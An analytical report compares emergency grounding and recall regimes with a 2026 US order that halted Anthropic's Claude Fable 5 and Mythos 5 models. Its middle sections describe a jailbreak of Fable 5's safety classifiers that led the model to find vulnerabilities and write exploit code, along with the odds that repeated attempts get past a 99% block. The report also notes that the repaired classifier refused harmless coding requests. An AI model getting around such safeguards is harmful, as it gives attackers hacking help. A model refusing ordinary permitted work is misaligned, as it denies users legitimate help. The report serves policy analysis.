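If the engineers were right and the risk was constant, waiting three days carried a 1.4% chance of another crash. With about 170 people on board, that means between two and three expected deaths. The real figure was probably lower because so many countries had already grounded their planes. Still, the FAA could have lifted a mistaken grounding within days, so the estimate seems reason enough to have acted sooner. The agency grounded the planes when wreckage and satellite data showed similarities between the crashes.

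The FAA was much faster in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) grounded 171 planes until airlines had inspected them. Alaska had already stopped flying its 65 MAX 9s and had cleared 18 of them to fly again based on earlier maintenance checks, according to Flightradar24 (2024), but the FAA's order overrode that clearance.

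The planes then stayed grounded for much longer than an inspection takes. The FAA estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours (AviationPros, *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s*), but Alaska first had to wait for instructions on what to inspect. The FAA approved the inspection process on January 24, 18 days after the order.

The memory of 2019 probably made the FAA act faster, but the agency also had much better evidence. Investigators could see which part had failed and check the same part on every other plane, whereas in 2019 they had to infer a software fault from two wrecks abroad. A jailbreak that any tester can repeat is similar to the missing panel. An AI agent that misbehaves in one run out of many thousands is closer to the MCAS case, because two incidents with the same cause may look unrelated and the evidence is in the developer's records.

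### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped on top of her, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The DMV lacked the full video for the first 11 of the 22 days, then had it for another 11 while Cruise's cars were still driving.

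Cruise said at the time that it had shared the material promptly and voluntarily. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody had told them about the dragging. Even if the poor connection was to blame for the video, the DMV had to learn about the dragging, the most important fact, from someone else. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

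The suspension took effect immediately, had no end date, and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the problems. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the request would not pause the order, and police could impound any car that kept driving without a valid permit. The ban was narrow in that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Within days, Cruise also stopped its driverless service in the rest of the US, where California's order did not apply. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the crash and its aftermath did Cruise far more harm than a typical fine would have.

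### Disconnecting SolarWinds overnight

In 2020 hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds product that many federal agencies used. On December 13, the day the hack became public, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the government's civilian networks, issued the emergency directive *ED 21-01*. It required agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. Their chief information officers had to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so.

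CISA required agencies with the necessary expertise to copy the memory of affected machines before switching them off, because a shutdown can destroy evidence. No agency could reinstall Orion without CISA's permission, even if SolarWinds released a repaired version. An AI regulator could use both rules. Logs and a copy of the faulty model should be preserved when a system is stopped, and the provider should not be the only one to decide that a new version is safe.

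MSSP Alert reported at the time that it was unclear how many agencies had met the deadline. The tampered updates had circulated since the spring, so the hackers had had months to move from Orion into other systems. Disconnecting Orion did not remove them, and CISA told agencies to rebuild machines and reset passwords. Similarly, stopping an AI model prevents new attacks with that model but does not recover stolen data or remove malware already installed.

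The directive also applied only to federal civilian agencies, not to private companies, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. An agency that used Orion through an outside supplier was responsible for finding the affected system and contacting the supplier.

### Agencies that miss their patch deadlines

CISA also keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are already using. From November 2021, a binding order required federal agencies to fix each flaw on the list by a deadline, usually a few weeks away. This is a useful comparison because the SolarWinds order was also binding, but repairing software takes more work than disconnecting it.

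*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans of more than a million organisations to see how many met CISA's deadlines for fixing known exploited flaws, which bind only federal agencies. Organisations fixed about 40% of the flaws on time. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the figure was 53.6% at federal agencies and 34.2% elsewhere. A binding deadline therefore seems to help, but federal agencies still had almost half of these flaws open after a week.

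The comparison is imperfect because the scans covered only about a fifth of the list and mostly internet-facing systems, and they could not always detect whether an organisation had protected a vulnerable machine in another way. Edwards also found that large organisations fix flaws faster, which may explain part of the federal agencies' lead. Edwards's employer, Bitsight, sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that organisations are slow to fix flaws.

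CISA's own figures are more favorable. In 2023 a senior official told Congress that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies (The Record's *CISA*). Agencies may well have cleared their oldest flaws and still missed many short deadlines, which are the better guide for an emergency stop. CISA's *BOD 22-01* notes that attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, so even agencies that met a three-week deadline often fixed flaws after attacks had begun.

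Agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2026 CISA replaced the rule with one that gives agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and requires them to check for intruders (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). CISA gave agencies 180 days to adapt, until December 7, so it is too early to tell whether they can meet the shorter deadline.

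Some agencies also reported repairs that had not worked. On September 25, 2025, CISA (2025) ordered agencies to find every device of certain Cisco firewall models and send CISA memory files by the end of the next day. Agencies also had to submit a full inventory by October 2 (SecurityWeek). On November 12, CISA announced that agencies had marked devices as "patched" although the new software was still vulnerable, and that attackers were still exploiting the flaws (The Record). This was presumably an honest mistake, and CISA found it by analysing the data in the agencies' reports. It could not have done so if the agencies had only answered yes or no.

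### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the update at 05:27. By then the fault had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand on each machine. The US airline Delta alone cancelled around 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike reported on July 29 that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

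No regulator could have acted faster than CrowdStrike, whose withdrawal of the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. A hosted AI model is easier to repair because the provider can restore the previous version on its own servers for every user at once. Downloaded copies would need repairing one by one, like the crashed computers.

CrowdStrike could change millions of computers within minutes, which is why one mistake did so much damage. A regulator would want the same speed and reach in an emergency, but requiring every copy of a model to obey a remote stop command would create a similar risk. An error or a hacker could shut down hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Providers could reduce that risk by testing the command on a small group of machines first, though this would delay the full shutdown somewhat.

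### Which conditions AI models meet

An airline needs a certificate to fly and Cruise needed a permit to run cars without drivers, so regulators could stop either by suspending its permission to operate. AI providers in the EU and the US need no general licence to run a model, so regulators there have no such licence to suspend. The approval requirement in the proposed MONITOR Act would come closest to changing this. Licensing everyone who runs a model would be unworkable, and even a licence for large providers could keep out smaller competitors. A licence limited to the companies that develop or host the most capable models would avoid much of that problem, but would not cover people who run downloaded weights.

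A *complete register* lets the regulator know whom to contact. The FAA sent its MAX 9 order to all known US owners and operators, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024). CISA had no such list of Cisco devices and had to ask for one during the emergency. A regulator needs no register of users for a model that only its provider runs, but a register of hosts would be useful for other models. Suppose ten equally busy companies host a model and the regulator knows of seven. Stopping those seven gives coverage of at most 0.7, but coverage could fall close to zero if a routing service automatically sends their traffic to the other three.

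The regulator also needs an *established channel for orders*. Airlines know what an airworthiness directive is and have staff who must act on it, and CISA gives agencies a reporting template and a contact address. But OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to an address for public tips and sat unread. This is the easiest condition to meet for AI. Providers and cloud companies could each name someone on duty at all hours with the authority to switch a model off, and regulators could run drills with them.

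It is harder to agree on a *safe state*, the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. A plane is safe on the ground, and the FAA's order let planes in flight get there. But a safe state can be wrong for the situation. Cruise's car pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions but not with a person under the car. A chatbot can return an error. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's data may do more damage by stopping abruptly than by finishing, yet letting it finish is dangerous if the agent itself is the problem. The provider and its customers therefore need to decide in advance where in a task an agent can safely stop and who takes over.

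*Penalties that operators fear* seem to matter, though the evidence is mixed. The FAA's 2019 order lists modest fines of up to $13,333 per flight for small businesses and $1,466 for pilots. But an airline could also lose its certificate, and therefore its business. Federal agencies faced no penalty for late patches and often missed the deadlines. Part of this difference comes from the task, since parking a plane is easier than updating thousands of computers. Airlines also have their own reasons not to fly a plane that may crash. An AI provider in the EU risks a fine but has no operating certificate to lose.

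In aviation, anyone can also check whether operators obey, an advantage that AI regulators mostly lack. The public could use a flight-tracking website to watch the last MAX planes land. An AI regulator can send test requests to a public API to see whether a model is still available, but it cannot see a copy on a company's private servers or tell whether a provider has kept the same model running under a new name. As with the Cisco devices, it would need technical records from the operator and someone able to check them.

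## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within five hours, and most users did not get Fable 5 back until July 1. Italy had stopped ChatGPT within its borders in 2023, but the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

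Both products ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A serious weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given the public the same abilities.

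### From release to shutdown

Much of the hour-by-hour record comes from journalists' anonymous sources, often from one side of the dispute. The most detailed account is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The evidence for the evening of June 12 is firmer because Anthropic published when the letter arrived, and two monitoring sites copied the companies' status notices: IsDown in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

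| Eastern time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around Fable 5's safeguards | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official, Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source, Axios |
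| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| June 12, about 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | IsDown, if its times are in UTC |
| June 12, 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that it is revoking access | Pingoru |
| June 12, by about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Amazon's report came about two days after the release, and the government issued the order less than a day later. The cutoff followed about four hours and 40 minutes after the order. The technical work probably took less time than that, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives were still arguing with officials after they learned that export rules were coming.

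At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning to warn them, according to Axios, which did not name the companies. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, Amazon's report was closer to a commissioned inspection than to a complaint from a competitor. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

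The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Anthropic's side told journalists that the 1 p.m. call was the first to mention a national security threat and gave no details. Officials described hours of requests before that call, and Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. Both accounts can be true only if the earlier talks were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat. No record of the calls is public, so the 90-minute demand is much less certain than the letter that followed it.

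### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person worldwide, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, and under its terms American users could have kept both models. The restriction became a recall because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

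An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. Blocking every address outside the United States would have left a foreign engineer in California with access and cut off Americans abroad. Many people also reached Fable 5 through other companies' products, so Anthropic might not have known who they were. It could have asked its direct customers for proof of citizenship, but that would have taken days at least. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the letter threatened prosecution, which made it risky to rely on an unreliable check.

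The order may also have slowed the repair. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a control covering Anthropic's foreign staff could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the model. The Commerce Department exempted the foreign employees for Mythos 5 on June 26, two weeks into the stop. An emergency order that covers a developer's own staff should take effect with an exemption for the people working on the repair.

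### The shutdown at Amazon, Microsoft and their customers

The Commerce Department addressed its letter to Anthropic, which then had to get the cloud companies to act. AWS sold the model through both Amazon Bedrock, which it operates itself, and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). In a status notice posted about 36 minutes after Anthropic's own, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Amazon had reported the jailbreak and was a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to resist.

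The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) lists Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot among the other services that lost the model. Google Cloud also lost the model, since Anthropic later had to restore it there. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the stop affected some access in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, but it is a write-up of a consultant's commentary and a weaker source than the companies' own notices.

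Smaller resellers may have had no warning. Netlify, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. At 4:25 a.m. on June 13, about 11 hours after the letter, Netlify reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). The stop worked without any action by Netlify because the model was no longer available. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned, presumably because it had dealt with the failing requests.

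The State of AI reports that running sessions began to fail and new requests went to another model, consistent with what Anthropic had told users to expect. AWS had advertised Fable 5 for complex tasks that run for long periods without human intervention, which are the tasks an abrupt stop damages most. No count of interrupted tasks is public, but the model had been available for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it.

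### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly imposed export controls. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by starting a fix or pausing access.

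Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards had narrow gaps of this kind, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

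On June 30, Anthropic published a fuller account that was slightly less favorable to the company. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the less capable models in the test.

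If these results are right, stopping Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm this finding could cause, because an attacker could switch to a weaker model. But the comparison doesn't show how much further the technique could go, because strong and weak models perform alike on easy flaws. The government's worry would have been justified if the same approach had worked on hard targets that only a model like Mythos 5 could attack.

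Anthropic replied that it had designed Fable 5's safeguards with a wide safety margin. The classifiers blocked dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and many that were probably harmless, so that a small gap would expose only harmless behaviour. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had reached this margin but none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is a reasonable explanation of how the classifiers could fail without much danger, but it depends on Anthropic's judgment of where the margin ends, and Amazon's report is not public.

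#### What outside experts made of it

At least one independent expert read the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the order went much further than the findings justified. She said the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask and that AI models need to answer. Her opinion carries weight because she had seen the evidence, though Anthropic chose to show it to her. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, called the action "simply cartoonish". A group of cybersecurity experts also wrote a letter urging the government to reverse the order.

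There may have been another reason for the order. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor did not know what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company. If the suspicion was correct, it would explain the hurry much better than Amazon's findings do. But the claim comes from one outlet, and the government has published nothing to support it.

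*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests a government could use in such a case. The incremental-risk test is whether a model lets an adversary do more than other available tools already do, and Anthropic's defence depends on it. The capability-based test is only whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the capability-based test, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, but this test could apply to nearly every advanced model.

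The administration did not apply either test consistently. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That sounds like a capability test, but Fable 5 would have met it on June 9, when the government apparently raised no objection. Only the officials' opinion of the safeguards had changed by June 12. The decision therefore depended on whether the jailbreak gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, and Anthropic has published more evidence on this than the government has.

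Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, the center thought highly of even the original safeguards. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review. Officials had less than a day between Amazon's call and the letter, so any new tests must have been brief.

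The government's motives were harder to judge because of its poor relations with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, but Sacks denied that it was connected to that dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by disclosing the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models faced the same treatment. The order could be right even if some of its supporters had bad motives, but the government had published no reasons for outsiders to assess.

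### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department can issue one very quickly because it doesn't have to consult the public first. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but according to Just Security, the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

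The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the letter warned of this risk in connection with China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

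Neither provision clearly covers what the order did. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But that rule applies only to particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and British hospital staff. More basically, both provisions regulate exports and transfers of an item, and someone who types a question into a chatbot does not obviously receive an item.

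Export law applies most easily to the model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology, so giving them to a foreigner would probably be an export. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never received the weights, which stayed on the servers of Anthropic and its cloud partners. A control on the weights alone would have affected only people with direct access to them, such as some of Anthropic's employees.

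Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the law is unlikely to cover ordinary use. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers. BIS had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if nobody transfers technology or source code.

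Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. If BIS already had that power, the bill would be largely unnecessary. This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency probably already has.

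The Commerce Department's best reply may be based on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. If a foreign company can copy much of Fable 5's ability by sending it millions of questions, access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. A skilled engineer can work backward from object code, which computers run, to something like the source code that programmers wrote. Yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It would be odd to treat the equally laborious copying of a model more strictly.

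Rozenshtein viewed the government's position more favorably. He considered the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested another argument, that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use cyberweapons. Users clearly receive the answers, so this argument would avoid the problem of what counts as a release. But he published his article on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers, so the Commerce Department had not made that argument.

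Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than this suggests, because he also thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The order looks vulnerable as it applies to ordinary users, while a narrower order about weights or dangerous answers would have been easier to defend. Mayer Brown describes another option, in which BIS identifies the technical features that worry it and publishes a control covering every model that has them. That would take longer, but other developers would know when they might face an order.

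#### A lawsuit without a ruling

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's product depended on Anthropic's models and that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "existential". It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and that the model's output was informational material, which another export-related law protects.

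Legion's claim of existential harm seems exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. Its objection to the process was stronger, because it had lost a service without warning and had no published order or reasons to challenge.

The court never decided the case. Legion dropped it after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The controls had ended only a week after the complaint. A short emergency stop can easily escape review this way, because the party it harms loses its reason to sue before a judge rules. The legal basis remains untested, so the Commerce Department could use it again and the next company could contest it with the same arguments.

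On June 18, a group of House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with questions about what they called a significant new application of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules. In response to similar concerns, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to developers that do not follow the June 2 executive order, which asks them to share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary, but the threat of another letter puts pressure on developers to comply.

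### The repair and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. The company trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers in the remaining cases might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8.

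A 99% block rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and answers for 30 days to study misuse, and 100 near-identical attacks from one account should be easy to spot. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

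Anthropic acknowledged that, after the repair, the classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Within days some users were complaining that the model was more restricted than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier over the following weeks. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, these users lost some useful answers so that the classifier could block a technique that added little to what other models already offered.

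Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government could approve Mythos 5's customers one by one because there were so few. Fable 5 had many more users, so its return had to wait until officials accepted its safeguards.

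The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on June 30. In return, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to:

- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards
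- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock
- open a programme through which outside researchers could submit jailbreaks of Fable 5

It also began working with other companies to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks. These commitments have no published penalties, so the government presumably relies mainly on the possibility of another letter to enforce them.

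Fable 5 returned on July 1 to Anthropic's website, developer platform, Claude Code and workplace assistant Claude Cowork. Anthropic had expected cloud platforms to take longer, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working there the same day. GitHub also announced the model's return to Copilot on July 1, in a post copied by TraeAI (2026). DeepLearning.AI's article reports only that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got access soon after Anthropic's own users.

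The order also affected other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). It released the model more widely in July. Delaying a release is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already use. OpenAI said publicly that such reviews were not sustainable. In June, an official told Axios that any future Mythos-level model would have to go through the administration first, which one source called a "de-facto licensing regime".

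European politicians concluded that their countries depended too heavily on American companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. If foreign customers respond by choosing models that the US government cannot switch off, later American orders will have less effect, and measurements of the 19-day interruption would not include that loss of effectiveness.

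### Fast because the provider complied

The Fable 5 order shows that a government can take a widely available model offline worldwide in an evening, less than a day after learning of a fault. That is faster than Italy's stop of ChatGPT and about as fast as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX 9. The number of users hardly affected the speed because Anthropic and a few cloud companies could cut everyone off at once.

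But nobody can calculate how much harm the stop averted. Anthropic said on June 12 that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and the government has published no such case. If there was no real harm to stop, even perfect coverage achieved only the precautions that Anthropic then took. Those precautions may be valuable, but the government might have obtained some of them with a few more days of negotiation. Officials said they had spent hours on persuasion before turning to the order.

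Anthropic resisted the request, keeping Fable 5 online through the 90-minute deadline if its source's account is right, but complied once it had the order in a formal letter. A threat had been enough in the TikTok Lite case, but here it took an order. Anthropic had strong reasons to obey, because it faced criminal penalties and, as Bove points out, relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It could also still sell all its other models, so complying did it fairly little harm compared with a fight.

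A provider with less to lose might have asked a court that evening to suspend the order. It would have had good arguments, because it is unclear whether remote use is an export. The judge would have had to weigh a secret national security assessment against a disputed technical finding, perhaps within hours. If the provider had kept the model running in the meantime, the Commerce Department would have had to choose between prosecuting it and sending separate orders to the cloud companies. Neither route has a precedent for an AI model, so the cutoff time of under five hours is a poor guide to how long a contested stop would take.

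The order worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic and its cloud partners held the only known copies of the weights. According to Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, but people outside the United States could already download it. A letter to its Chinese developer would not have removed any copies already downloaded, and the Commerce Department did not try to send one.

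## What share of a recalled product is repaired or recovered

Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from all its users in an evening because it did not need their help, but most product recalls need users' help. Within about 15 months of offering a repair, US carmakers fix a little over 60% of the cars they recall. For household products already in people's homes, the recorded share repaired or recovered is about 6%. Tesla repairs well over 90% of its recalled cars when it can do so by sending them new software. These figures are a useful guide to how a recall of AI models might go, but each depends heavily on what the regulator counts.

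### How regulators calculate the rate

The completion rate is the share of recalled units that someone has repaired, returned or otherwise dealt with. For cars, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out the formula of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

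A vehicle also counts as remedied if a dealer inspected it and found that it needed no repair. When NHTSA averages the completion rates of several recalls, it gives more weight to the larger ones. In its example, Fiat Chrysler remedied all of the roughly 700 vehicles in one 2020 recall and 86% of the roughly 3,000 in another. The weighted average is 89%, while a simple average would be 93%.

Subtracting unavailable vehicles makes sense because nobody can repair a car that no longer exists, but it inflates the completion rate if some of those vehicles are still on the road. In the largest US recall, of Takata air bags that could explode and spray metal into the car, manufacturers classed up to 30% of the affected vehicles as unreachable, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Suppose dealers repair 56 of 100 recalled cars and the manufacturer lists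 30 as unreachable. The completion rate is 56/70, or 80%. If half of those 30 cars are still on the road, the true rate is 56/85, or about 66%. One company found that as many as half of the vehicles in transit had been wrongly labeled unreachable, and NHTSA has no way to check the manufacturers' figures.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can understate a recall's effect, because it divides by the number of products distributed and usually can't tell how many of them people have thrown away. Suppose a company sold 1,000 heaters and owners had discarded 300 of them before the recall. After hearing about the recall, owners return 60 for a refund and throw away another 240. The recorded rate is 60/1,000, or 6%, but the recall removed 300 of the 700 heaters still in use, or about 43%.

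The difference between a 62% rate for a car recall and a 6% rate for a heater recall may be smaller than it looks. NHTSA's figure is too high if manufacturers exclude cars that are still on the road, and the CPSC's is too low if owners discard the product without reporting it.

### Why so many recalled cars go unrepaired

For vehicle recalls that the major manufacturers issued from 2018 to 2022, the weighted average completion rate was 62.1% at the fifth quarterly report. The rate for a single year can be quite different. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, measured 15 months after a repair became available. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's newest figure is 65.8%, for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. By all three measures,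 about a third of the vehicles were still unrepaired more than a year after a free repair became available. US law does not require owners to get the repair.

NHTSA tested 13 possible explanations and found that three were the most predictive: the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the manufacturer, and the delay before a repair was available.

| Factor | High completion rate | Low completion rate |
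|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest vehicle | 84.1% at up to 3 years | Probably 34.2% at 10 years or more |
| Manufacturer | Above 80% for Subaru | 49.0% for BMW |
| Time until a repair is available | About 80% within 60 days | About 50% after a year |

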